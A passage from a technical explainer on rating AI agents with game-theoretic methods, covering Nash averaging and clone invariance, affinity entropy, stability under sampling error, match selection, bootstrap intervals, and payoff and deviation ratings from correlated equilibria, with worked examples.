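| B | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.67 |
| C | −2.2 | −0.9 | −1.55 | −1.33 |

The equilibria are all the mixes of A1 and A2. Neither B nor C can have any weight, because if either did, A1 would have a positive expected payoff. Maximum entropy gives A1 and A2 half the weight each, which puts B slightly ahead of C. After A2 is copied, A1, A2 and the copy get a third each. A2 and its copy now have two thirds of the weight between them, so C, which does relatively well against A2, passes B.

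The old weights still form an equilibrium, with half on A1 and a quarter on each version of A2. But three equal weights have higher entropy (1.10 versus 1.04), so Nash averaging selects them, and A1's weight falls from 50% to 33%. B ranks above C only if A1 has more than about 48% of the weight, so B no longer ranks above C once the copy is added.

This example contradicts the theorem as Balduzzi and colleagues state it. *Deviation Ratings* and Liu and colleagues repeat the claim that Nash averaging is clone-invariant in two-player zero-sum games. The claim is correct when every equilibrium gives the same ratings, for example when the equilibrium is unique.

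Voting theorists avoid the problem by defining clone invariance over the whole set of equilibrium mixes. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) studies maximal lotteries, the equilibrium mixes of a game whose payoffs are majority margins. Its version of clone invariance requires the possible weights on the other candidates to be the same before and after copying. The correspondence between equilibria guarantees this, because the rule never has to select one mix.

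Their definition of clones also covers more than exact copies. Candidates count as clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, so one clone may still beat another. For example, three versions of a model might beat one another in a cycle but have identical records against all other models. Together, the three get the weight that a single version would get, split according to the equilibrium of the game played only among them.

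### How often do games have several equilibria?

A game has more than one equilibrium only if there is an exact coincidence in its payoffs. If A1 beat A2 by any margin, A1 would have all the weight, B would be rated −1 and C −2.2, and copying A2 would change nothing. *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games* (2026) gives another example, in which two of four strategies draw and the first can have any weight from one third to two thirds. If the first beats the second by a margin $t$, however small, the only equilibrium has weights proportional to 2, 1, $t$ and 0.

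*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that the equilibrium for maximal lotteries is unique when an odd number of voters rank the candidates without ties. The equilibrium is also unique for win rates between agents if every pair plays the same odd number of games and no game is drawn.

Exact ties are nevertheless common in small or coarse datasets. Two agents can easily split ten games evenly, and agents often have identical results on pass-or-fail tasks. Some ties come from missing data. For example, Khalaf and colleagues set the margin between two models to zero if nobody has compared them. An evaluator can check whether a tie matters by finding each agent's lowest and highest possible ratings across all equilibria. In a zero-sum game, this takes two linear programs per agent.

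The way an evaluator normalises scores can also break the guarantee. Copying an agent doesn't change the lowest or highest score on any task, so min-max scaling gives the original agents the same scores. If the evaluator instead subtracts each task's mean and divides by a measure of spread, the copy changes both quantities, so the original agents' scores change and the game is different.

### An entropy that ignores copies

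Liu and colleagues replace Shannon entropy with a measure that accounts for similarity between strategies, because Shannon entropy treats every listed strategy as distinct. With two strategies, the most even mix gives each a half, but if one of them appears in $b$ versions, those versions get a total of $b/(b+1)$.

Their measure, affinity entropy, starts from a table of similarities, $K_{ij}$, which run from 0 to 1, with 1 for exact copies. For a mix $x$,

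$$H_a(x) = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big[1 - \sum_i \big((Ux)_i\big)^{\rho+1}\Big], \qquad U_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{\big(\sum_k K_{kj}^{\,\rho+1}\big)^{1/(\rho+1)}},$$

where $\rho$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If all the strategies are completely dissimilar, $U$ leaves the mix unchanged and $H_a$ is an existing measure called Tsallis entropy, which approaches Shannon entropy as $\rho$ approaches 0.

Now suppose that similarities are 1 between copies and 0 otherwise. Let group $c$ contain $n_c$ copies with a total weight of $m_c$. For each strategy in the group, $(Ux)_i = m_c\,n_c^{-1/(\rho+1)}$. Raising this to the power $\rho+1$ gives $m_c^{\rho+1}/n_c$, and adding up the $n_c$ equal terms gives $m_c^{\rho+1}$. Therefore

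$$H_a(x) = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big[1 - \sum_c m_c^{\,\rho+1}\Big].$$

Only the total weight of each group matters, not the number of copies in it. The equilibria of the original and enlarged games correspond in the same way. In a two-player zero-sum game, choosing the equilibrium with the highest affinity entropy therefore gives the same ratings before and after copying, even if there are several equilibria.

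In the example with A1 and A2, setting $\rho = 1$ means minimising the sum of the squared group weights. A1 gets half the weight, and A2 and its copy share the other half. How they divide it is not determined, but this doesn't affect any rating. B stays at −1.5 and C at −1.55, so the ranking doesn't change.

Liu and colleagues use affinity entropy less directly. They first find the mix with the highest affinity entropy, whether or not it is an equilibrium. This target gives every group of copies the same total weight. To select a Nash equilibrium, they then follow a path of logit equilibria, adjusted to favour the target, as the temperature falls towards zero. In the example, the target gives a quarter each to A1, the two versions of A2 together, B and C. As the temperature falls, the weights of B and C fall to zero, while A1 and the A2 pair approach one half each, so the ratings are again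 −1.5 and −1.55.

The guarantee covers only exact copies, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, they compute the similarity of two strategies as $K = \exp(-D/(2\sigma)^2)$, where $D$ is the average squared difference between the strategies' payoffs and $\sigma^2$ is set to one millionth. The treatment of near-copies therefore depends on the units of payoff. Two strategies whose payoffs always differ by 0.001 have a similarity of about 0.78, but multiplying all payoffs by 100 reduces it to practically zero. Multiplying $\sigma$ by the same factor as the payoffs would prevent this.

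Adding a strategy that is a mixture of others can also change the ratings under affinity entropy. For instance, a service that passes a quarter of its games to A1 and the rest to A2 would draw with both, beat B by 1.75 and beat C by 1.225. Since it is not an exact copy of either agent, affinity entropy gives A1, A2 and the service a third of the weight each. B's rating becomes −1.58 and C's −1.44, which reverses their order again. *Deviation Ratings* calls resistance to such additions mixture invariance, and its method has this property because it doesn't have to select a single equilibrium. Nash averaging has it too when the original equilibrium is unique, since the evaluator can replace the service's weight with the corresponding weights on A1 and A2.

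## How stable are the ratings when payoffs are estimated from data?

A small error in the payoffs can change a Nash average greatly, because it may shift the opponents' weights, and a strategy's rating can depend heavily on those weights. The same error can't make the estimated equilibrium much easier to beat.

Payoffs estimated from data always contain sampling error. For two evenly matched agents, the 95% confidence interval for one agent's win rate is about ±10 percentage points after 100 games and ±1 point after 10,000.

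### What the continuity theorem guarantees

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a continuity theorem for games between agents. Let $A$ be the true table, $\hat A$ the estimated one, and $\epsilon$ the largest error in any entry. If $p^*$ is an equilibrium mix of the estimated table, then agent $i$'s true expected payoff against it is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j \;=\; \sum_j \hat A_{ij}\,p^*_j + \sum_j (A_{ij}-\hat A_{ij})\,p^*_j \;\le\; 0 + \epsilon.$$

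The first sum is at most 0 because no agent has a positive payoff against an equilibrium mix. The second is a weighted average of errors, so it is at most $\epsilon$. The mix earns exactly 0 against itself, so no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating from it. This is called an $\epsilon$-equilibrium.

When agents are rated on tasks, the limit on what a player can gain by switching is $2\epsilon$, because the estimates may understate the payoff from switching and also overstate the player's current payoff, each by up to $\epsilon$.

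The highest rating is stable too. It equals the value of the game, and changing every score by at most $\epsilon$ changes the score any mix guarantees by at most $\epsilon$. The theorem gives no such limit for the other ratings, and Balduzzi and colleagues call the property "quite weak".

### An example of a jump

Their example adds a rock-paper-scissors cycle, $C$, to a small amount of a game with a clear order of skill, $T$. In the table for $C + \epsilon T$, $\epsilon$ is the amount of $T$ rather than an error:

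| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | $1+\epsilon$ | $-1+2\epsilon$ |
| Agent 2 | $-1-\epsilon$ | 0 | $1+\epsilon$ |
| Agent 3 | $1-2\epsilon$ | $-1-\epsilon$ | 0 |

While $\epsilon$ is below ½, agent 3 beats agent 1 and the three agents still form a cycle. The equilibrium weights are $(1+\epsilon)/3$, $(1-2\epsilon)/3$ and $(1+\epsilon)/3$, and all three ratings are 0. Once $\epsilon$ passes ½, agent 1 beats both others and has all the weight, so agent 2's rating is its payoff against agent 1 alone.

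| $\epsilon$ | Agent 3's win rate against agent 1 | Equilibrium weights | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 50.5% | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 49.5% | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

No payoff differs by more than 0.04 between the two tables, yet agent 2's rating falls by 1.51. Its losses to agent 1 and its wins against agent 3 used to cancel, and now only the losses affect its rating. The plain averages are $\epsilon$, 0 and $-\epsilon$, so they barely change.

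The continuity theorem still holds. If the second table contains the true payoffs and the evaluator has estimated the first, no agent can gain more than 0.02 against the estimated mix. This bound is useful for choosing a team of agents that is hard to beat, but not for judging how good agent 2 is.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* states that the ratings from an approximate equilibrium differ from the true ones by no more than the equilibrium's error. The second table is a counterexample, because no agent can gain more than 0.01 against an even mix of agents 1 and 3, but agent 2's rating against that mix is 0 instead of −1.51.

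### How many matches are enough?

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, calculate how much data makes the estimated equilibrium an $\epsilon$-equilibrium of the true game. For a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it is enough to average

$$\frac{8\log(2mn/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

results in each cell, and the guarantee then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose ten agents play one another, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. To be 95% sure that no agent can gain more than 0.1 (5 percentage points of win rate), the evaluator needs about 6,600 games per pairing, or 300,000 in all. Halving the tolerance quadruples these numbers.

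In the worst case, no method can avoid this growth with $1/\epsilon^2$. But for certain games with two strategies per player, Maiti and colleagues show that the data needed to find mixes whose expected payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the game's value grows only as $1/\epsilon$. With three or more strategies on one side, the evaluator may also have to work out which of them belong in the support. The amount of data this takes depends on a gap that is zero if the game has several equilibria.

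An accurate Nash-average ranking requires identifying the equilibrium's support, the set of agents it gives positive probability, and no number of matches chosen in advance can guarantee that. In the example, the ranking depends on whether agent 3 wins slightly more or slightly less than half its games against agent 1. Estimating that win rate to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 38,000 games for that pairing alone, and the true win rate could be even closer to half.

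### Which match should come next?

In 2003, Walsh, Parkes and Das proposed choosing the matches that would most reduce the estimated error in a Nash equilibrium, according to *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021). *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studied α-Rank instead, and found that simulated soccer and poker games needed about 1,000 results for each combination of strategies to give reasonably accurate ratings. It also proposed ResponseGraphUCB, an algorithm that chooses matches as results come in. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every payoff and stops comparing two payoffs once their intervals no longer overlap. In one form of α-Rank, the ranking depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it is exactly right once every comparison is settled.

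The algorithm never finishes if two payoffs it compares are equal, and it needs many matches to tell nearly equal payoffs apart. With ten soccer agents, there were 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the algorithm used all 100,000 matches allowed.

Rashid and colleagues objected that some of these comparisons hardly affect the ranking. Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible payoff tables, predicts the result of each possible match, and chooses the match expected to most reduce uncertainty about the ranking. In a game where each player has four strategies, choosing one match took 80,000 α-Rank calculations. That can still be worthwhile when matches are slow, as in Dota 2, where a single game can last up to two hours.

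For Nash averaging, two kinds of match matter most. If the opponents' weights $p_j$ are already known, the variance of agent $i$'s rating is

$$\sum_j \frac{p_j^2\,\sigma_{ij}^2}{n_{ij}},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}^2$ is the variance of one result and $n_{ij}$ is the number of games. For a fixed total, this is lowest when $n_{ij}$ is proportional to $p_j\sigma_{ij}$. A newcomer to the three Go programs, whose weights are 79%, 7% and 14%, should therefore play about 11 times as many games against the value version as against the policy version, if the results are equally variable. The other important matches are those that could change the support, such as agent 1 against agent 3. A close match between two agents far from the support can wait.

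*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) analyses a method that repeatedly draws a plausible payoff table, given the results so far, and plays as if it were correct. Error is measured as the sum of what both players could gain by deviating. If the equilibrium is unique, the total error over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, or no faster than $\log T$ if each player uses a single strategy in that equilibrium, as when there is a clear champion. These bounds also apply only to deviation gains and don't guarantee accurate ratings.

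### A test of 17 methods

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* compares how quickly 17 algorithms find a good ranking over 10,000 rounds. In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent, and produces a new ranking. The simplest error measure is the share of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds, so an algorithm does well by getting the order right early.

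The synthetic data have 8 agents and 50 tasks. The agents' order on each task is a randomly altered version of a "true" order, and scores vary around means between 0 and 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A further test adds 8 near-copies of agents. The Atari data are scores for 8 agents on 57 games, simulated from published means and standard deviations. The reference ranking for Atari is the one that disagrees least with the rankings on the individual games.

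| Method | Synthetic | Synthetic with near-copies | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.260 |
| Elo | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| Nash averaging, batch | 0.088 | 0.116 | – |
| Nash averaging, online | – | 0.010 | 0.106 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization chooses ratings that minimise a smoothed count of disagreements with the observed results. Batch Nash averaging solves the game defined by the table of all results so far, while the online version adjusts the weights a little after each result and uses their average over time.

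Nash averaging does badly in most of these tests. According to the study, this is because the task player favours tasks on which agents score poorly, and these may rank the agents very differently from the reference. On 15 of the 57 Atari games, at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents are in a different order from the reference.

More data would not remove this kind of error, because the reference is a consensus across tasks, which Nash averaging isn't designed to estimate. Even with exact payoffs, its ranking could differ from the reference. The results are a good reason not to use Nash averaging to find a consensus, but they don't isolate the effect of noise. A better test of stability would compare each method's early rankings with its own ranking on the true payoffs.

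The results for the near-copies offer a hint about the effect of noise. Online Nash averaging has less than a tenth of the batch version's error on them, although both aim at the same kind of equilibrium. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* suggests that the online version may do better because its averaged weights change more smoothly.

### Reporting the uncertainty

The bootstrap is the usual way to put error bars on an equilibrium rating. For each pair of agents, the evaluator samples with replacement from the pair's results, drawing as many as the pair actually played. The evaluator then rebuilds the payoff table, solves for the maximum-entropy equilibrium again and recalculates every rating. Keeping the equilibrium weights fixed instead would miss the jumps they can make when the payoffs change. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of an agent's ratings form its interval.

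Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, applied the rating method of Liu and colleagues to 1,000 such resamples of 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which language models play hidden roles and try to deceive or expose one another. The intervals for GPT-5.2 (−1.72% to −0.52%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (−1.98% to −0.64%) overlap, so the data don't clearly separate the two. The top model's interval was 0.22 points wide, against 2.3 for the lowest-rated model. Intervals at the top are narrow partly because equilibrium ratings give every strategy in the support the same top rating in each resample, whatever the noise.

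The resampling has to match how the data were generated. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which uses the bootstrap for Elo ratings, resamples games separately for each order of the two players, since moving first may be an advantage. In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample whole episodes of 100 hands, because the models keep a memory of earlier hands within an episode. If a player has a perfect record, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in the win rate. The evaluator could instead draw the win rate from a distribution that allows for some losses.

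An interval can also hide the fact that a rating jumps between two values. Suppose each pair among agents 1, 2 and 3 plays 1,000 games. Agents 1 and 3 split theirs evenly, agent 1 beats agent 2 in 818 games, and agent 2 beats agent 3 in 818. In about half the resamples, agent 3 comes out ahead of agent 1 and agent 2 is rated 0. In most of the rest, agent 2 is rated near −1.5. The 95% interval for agent 2's rating is roughly −1.6 to 0, and the mean is about −0.75, though almost no resample produces a rating near that mean.

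It is therefore more informative to report how often each agent enters the support and how often it ranks above each rival. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of decks in a trading card game, reports that the core decks appear in over 96% of resampled equilibria. It also checks how much error a conclusion can withstand. One deck excluded from the equilibrium falls 40.4% short of the best response, and closing that gap would take an error of about 20% in the individual payoff entries, compared with a sampling error of 1.8% to 9%.

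The bootstrap can't detect bias from missing comparisons. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) considers data in which people compare only a few agents on each prompt. If a model fills in the missing payoffs, its errors carry over into the equilibrium, and every resample may repeat them. Ma and colleagues correct for this by comparing the model's predictions with the observed results, giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to be made.

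### Smoother equilibria

Ma and colleagues also make the equilibrium itself more stable by penalising each player for concentrating weight on a few agents. One penalty they suggest is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalised game has a single equilibrium. If the payoffs change, its weights move by at most $1/\lambda$ times the resulting change in the agents' expected payoffs against the old mix. Applied to $C + \epsilon T$, the penalty has this effect on agent 2's rating:

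| $\lambda$ | $\epsilon = 0.49$ | $\epsilon = 0.51$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash average) | 0 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.24 |

With the penalty, the ratings are no longer exactly invariant, a drawback Balduzzi and colleagues noted about a similar kind of smoothing. For example, all three agents in the pure cycle $C$ are rated 0, but adding a copy of agent 3 changes the ratings. Splitting weight between the two versions reduces the penalty, so together they get more than a third of the weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, agent 2 rises to 0.04, agent 1 rises to 0.01, and both versions of agent 3 fall to −0.05. The payoff units also matter, as they do with a fixed temperature, unless the evaluator rescales $\lambda$ along with the payoffs.

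If the penalty uses the total weight of each group of copies, as affinity entropy does, the ratings are again invariant to exact copies and stay at 0.

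## Can strategies be rated this way with more than two players or partly shared interests?

An evaluator can rate strategies in any finite game, but outside two-player zero-sum games, different equilibria may produce different rankings. The ranking then depends on which equilibrium the method uses, and sometimes on the relative units of the players' payoffs.

Football is an example of a game that isn't zero-sum. As Marris and colleagues point out, leagues award 3 points for a win and 1 for a draw. Two clubs that play each other twice average 1.5 points per match if each wins once, but only 1 if they draw both.

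A third player can also correct a weakness of the agent-versus-task game. Suppose agents J (3 and 1 on two tasks) and K (1 and 2) also attempt a third task, and both score 0. The task player then puts all its weight on the third task, and the agents tie at 0. *Deviation Ratings* suggests a game with two players who pick models, $m_A$ and $m_B$, and one who picks a task, $t$. If $T(m,t)$ is a model's score on a task, the payoffs are

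$$G_A = T(m_A,t) - T(m_B,t), \qquad G_B = -G_A, \qquad G_T = |G_A|.$$

The task player now earns nothing by picking a task that everyone fails, and favours tasks that separate the models.

### Why maximum entropy is no longer enough

The three equilibria of the concert game rate the first person's options differently:

| Equilibrium | Rating of Bach | Rating of Stravinsky | Payoffs of the two players |
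|---|---|---|---|
| Both hear Bach | 3 | 0 | 3, 2 |
| Both hear Stravinsky | 0 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| Both randomise | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |

The game would have 15 equilibria with four concerts instead of two, and 1,023 with ten, one for each non-empty set of concerts that the pair might randomise over.

Maximum entropy selects the equilibrium in which both players randomise, but in other games it may not select a single equilibrium. The uniqueness proof for two-player zero-sum games used the fact that a weighted average of two equilibrium mixes is also an equilibrium mix, which is not always true with more players or partly shared interests.

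Liu and colleagues use the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, to show a related problem. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −12 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the equilibrium with the highest entropy, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and swerving and driving straight both have a rating of −1/12.

If each driver gets a second copy of "straight", the old equilibrium has a total entropy of at most 0.689, even when the drivers split their weight between the copies. Two other equilibria have a total entropy of 0.693. In each, one driver always swerves and the other chooses evenly between the two copies of "straight". Maximum entropy can't choose between these two equilibria, and they give each driver opposite rankings. The driver who swerves rates swerving at −1 and going straight at −12, while the other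 rates them at 0 and 1.

Equilibria are also harder to compute in these games. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium multiply different players' probabilities together, so a linear program can't solve them in general. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras note that finding any Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete and that finding a specific one is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves either problem quickly for every large game.

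### Payoff ratings

Marris and colleagues make the problem easier by letting the players correlate their choices. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of strategies from a publicly known distribution, $\sigma$, and privately tells each player which strategy to use. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain, on average, by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw:

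$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[G_p(a'_p, a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big] \le 0 \quad\text{for every player } p \text{ and strategy } a'_p.$$

In the stricter correlated equilibrium, players also can't gain by changing strategy after hearing their own recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies both definitions.

These conditions are linear in $\sigma$, so the coarse correlated equilibria form a convex set. Exactly one of them has the highest entropy, and a computer can find it in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But the table grows quickly as players are added, and with seven players and ten strategies each, it covers ten million combinations.

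A strategy's payoff rating is its expected payoff, given that the mediator recommends it:

$$r_p(a_p) = \sum_{a_{-p}} G_p(a_p, a_{-p})\,\sigma(a_{-p}\mid a_p).$$

If the players choose independently, a player learns nothing about the others' choices from its own recommendation, so a strategy's payoff rating is its ordinary expected payoff against their mixes. In a two-player zero-sum game, selecting the coarse correlated equilibrium with maximum entropy makes the players' choices independent. The players' overall frequencies in any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, and the independent joint distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same frequencies. Every strategy with positive probability therefore has a payoff rating equal to its Nash average.

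In the concert game, the players can do better by correlating their choices. If the mediator sends both to Bach half the time and both to Stravinsky half the time, each gets 2.5 on average. If the second player kept following the mediator, the first would get only 1.5 by always choosing Bach and 1 by always choosing Stravinsky. The first player's payoff ratings are 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky.

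This isn't the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. Marris and colleagues select it with a tolerance, $\epsilon$, which is the largest deviation gain they allow. A negative tolerance means that every deviation must cost at least that much. They recommend the lowest tolerance that any distribution can meet, or one just above it, and then choose the distribution with the highest entropy. In the concert game, the choice of tolerance changes the first player's ratings:

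| Tolerance | Both Bach | Both Stravinsky | Each picks own favourite | Each picks the other's favourite | Rating of Bach | Rating of Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lowest possible) | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 25.3% | 18.7% | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.5 | 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.25, the uniform distribution qualifies, and the payoff ratings are the plain averages. An evaluator can therefore move gradually between a plain average and an equilibrium rating by adjusting the tolerance. Marris and colleagues also suggest a larger tolerance when payoffs are uncertain, because it reduces the effect of small errors.

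The method goes just above the lowest tolerance because a strategy has no payoff rating if the mediator never recommends it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both players always confess in every coarse correlated equilibrium, so staying silent has no payoff rating. A slightly higher tolerance gives every combination some probability, so every strategy has a rating, but that rating may not equal the Nash average. With the payoffs used earlier, the Nash average of silence is −9. The payoff rating of silence approaches −5.5 as the tolerance approaches zero from above, because the rare rounds in which a player stays silent are split evenly between a silent partner (−2) and a confessing one (−9).

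Copying a strategy can change these ratings too, because maximum entropy spreads probability over every listed combination of strategies. Marris and colleagues propose deleting duplicate strategies before solving the game, then dividing the original's probability equally among the copies. For noisy payoffs, they suggest weighting strategies by how similar they are to one another.

Adding a player also means choosing that player's payoffs. Marris and colleagues rate the tennis players Djokovic, Federer and Nadal in a game whose third player picks the court surface and gets the highest payoff from close matches. Grass produces the closest matches, so the third player picks it most of the time, and Djokovic comes out strongest on it. But only 12 of the 144 matches in the data were on grass. Elo ignores the surface, so it would have depended most on the 84 hard-court matches.

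### Offsets under correlated play

Marris, Gemp and Piliouras show that a positive affine change of each player's payoffs preserves the coarse correlated equilibria as well as the Nash equilibria, but it can change the order of the payoff ratings. Suppose the first concertgoer receives 2 extra whenever the second hears Stravinsky. This gives the first no reason to change plans, and the mediator still sends the pair to each concert half the time. But Stravinsky's rating rises from 2 to 4 while Bach's stays at 3, so Stravinsky now ranks first.

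The order changes because the players' choices are linked. When the mediator recommends Stravinsky to the first player, the second always hears Stravinsky too, so that rating includes the whole bonus, and the rating of Bach includes none of it. In general, an offset $b_p(a_{-p})$ adds

$$\sum_{a_{-p}} b_p(a_{-p})\,\sigma(a_{-p}\mid a_p)$$

to the rating of $a_p$, and under correlated play this amount may differ between strategies. A constant offset is still harmless, because it adds the same amount to every rating.

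### The limiting logit equilibrium

Another option is to keep the players independent and use a rule that selects one Nash equilibrium. In the logit equilibria described earlier, each player chooses all strategies with equal probability when the temperature is infinite. Gradually lowering the temperature traces a path of these equilibria, which ends at a Nash equilibrium called the limiting logit equilibrium. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) shows that for a broad class of such models, almost every game has a single path from the uniform starting point to a single equilibrium.

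The concert game is an exception. Its path forks at a temperature of about 1.24, but the branch that treats the two players symmetrically ends at the equilibrium in which both randomise. Marris and colleagues report that this equilibrium gives each concert a rating of 1.2, which they consider a poor result because independent players can't coordinate.

Opponent-dependent offsets don't affect where the path ends, and neither does multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number, but scaling players' payoffs by different amounts can. At a high temperature, the first player leans towards Bach and the second towards Stravinsky. With the original payoffs they lean equally strongly, so neither prevails. Doubling only the first player's payoffs makes that player lean more strongly towards Bach. When the temperature has fallen to about 2.5, the first player chooses Bach 60% of the time, which makes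 the second player indifferent. As the temperature falls further, Bach becomes the better choice for both, and in the limit both always choose Bach.

The first player's ratings, in the doubled units, are then 6 for Bach and 0 for Stravinsky. Doubling only the second player's payoffs leads to Stravinsky instead, and the first player's ratings are 0 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky. Neither change alters any player's incentives or the set of Nash equilibria, but the two changes produce opposite rankings.

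The same dependence appears in related models. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, find that a version with logarithmic noise selects the equilibrium where the square roots of the players' payoffs have the larger sum. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) derives this rule for two-player coordination games with any number of strategies. In the concert game, both equilibria have the same sum, $\sqrt3+\sqrt2$. Doubling the first player's payoffs changes the sums to $\sqrt6+\sqrt2 \approx 3.86$ for Bach and $\sqrt4+\sqrt3 \approx 3.73$ for Stravinsky, so the rule selects Bach.

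*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) reports a similar result for a model in which the players' precision depends on the game. Rescaling all payoffs together doesn't affect the predicted behaviour, but rescaling only one player's payoffs may.

Risk dominance, a much older criterion from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, avoids this dependence in games with two players and two strategies each. For each equilibrium, it multiplies the amounts the two players would lose by deviating alone, then compares the products. Both products are 6 in the concert game, and doubling one player's payoffs makes both 12. Zhang and Hofbauer prove that a path of quantal response equilibria need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

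An evaluator can remove the problem by converting each player's payoffs to the standard form of Marris, Gemp and Piliouras before tracing the path. Games that differ only by positive affine changes then have the same path.

### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (by Marris, Liu, Gemp, Piliouras and Lanctot) keeps the coarse correlated equilibria but replaces the payoff rating with a deviation gain:

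$$r_p(a'_p) = \sum_a \sigma^*(a)\,\big[G_p(a'_p,a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\big].$$

A strategy's rating is what a player would gain by always using it instead of following the mediator. In an equilibrium this gain is never positive, so the highest possible rating is 0.

The distribution $\sigma^*$ is the strictest coarse correlated equilibrium, and a computer finds it by solving a series of linear programs. Write $\delta_p^\sigma(a'_p)$ for the deviation gain under a distribution $\sigma$. In each round, the program solves

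$$\min_{\sigma,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_p^\sigma(a'_p) \le t \ \text{ for every strategy not yet rated},$$

while holding the deviation gains of the strategies already rated at their ratings. It then rates at $t$ the strategies that stop $t$ from going any lower. (The solver identifies these by their non-zero dual variables, which measure how much relaxing a constraint would improve the objective.) Each round rates at least one strategy, so the number of rounds is at most the total number of strategies.

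In the concert game, the lowest possible maximum gain is −1, reached when the mediator sends the pair to each concert half the time. The players' favourite concerts keep it from going lower, so Bach is rated −1 for the first player and Stravinsky −1 for the second. No other distribution reaches this minimum, so the next round simply records the remaining gain of −1.5 for each player's less preferred concert.

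The ratings are unique even when several distributions $\sigma^*$ produce them. In the first round, suppose every strategy had a gain strictly below $t$ in at least one optimal distribution. Gains are linear in $\sigma$, so averaging these distributions would put all the gains below $t$, which contradicts the definition of $t$ as the minimum. At least one strategy therefore has a gain of exactly $t$ in every optimal distribution. The payoffs alone determine $t$ and these strategies, and the same argument applies to the unrated strategies in each later round.

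Offsets that depend only on the opponents' strategies cancel out of every deviation gain, as in the proof of the rank-invariance theorem. They therefore leave the linear programs, and so the ratings, unchanged. This holds even under correlated play, where such offsets can change payoff ratings.

The proof of clone invariance is also short. Switching to a copy has the same gain as switching to the original, so the copy adds no new constraint. The mediator can also recommend the copy, but every combination that includes it has the same payoffs as the matching combination with the original. Adding the copy's probability to the original's therefore leaves every deviation gain unchanged, as does splitting the original's probability between the two in any proportion. The possible sets of gains are the same in both games, so the minimisation gives the same result. Unlike Nash averaging, the method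 never has to use entropy to choose between distributions, the step where copies caused problems.

A similar argument applies to strategies that are mixtures of others. *Deviation Ratings* illustrates this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 if they make the same move, and adds a fourth strategy that plays the game's equilibrium mix. The plain average ranks this mix third of the four, although it is the only strategy an opponent can't exploit, while the deviation ratings rate all four equally.

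### When the players' scales differ

The linear programs compare deviation gains across players, so the relative scales of the players' payoffs matter. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number multiplies every rating by that number, but the mediator's distribution can change if only one player's payoffs are doubled.

In the concert game, doubling the first player's payoffs changes the distribution from an even split to 60% Bach and 40% Stravinsky. The second player's ratings change from −1 for Stravinsky and −1.5 for Bach to −1.2 for both, even though that player's payoffs and the set of coarse correlated equilibria stay the same. This example doesn't contradict the invariance result in *Deviation Ratings*, which covers only offsets.

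The table shows how four methods rate the first player's options, with Bach before Stravinsky:

| Method | Original game | 2 extra when player 2 hears Stravinsky | Player 1's payoffs doubled | Player 2's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium | 1.2, 1.2 | 2.4, 2.4 | 2.4, 2.4 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Limiting logit equilibrium | 1.2, 1.2 | 2.4, 2.4 | 6, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Payoff rating, lowest tolerance | 3, 2 | 3, 4 | 6, 4 | 3, 2 |
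| Deviation rating | −1, −1.5 | −1, −1.5 | −1.6, −3.6 | −1.2, −1.2 |
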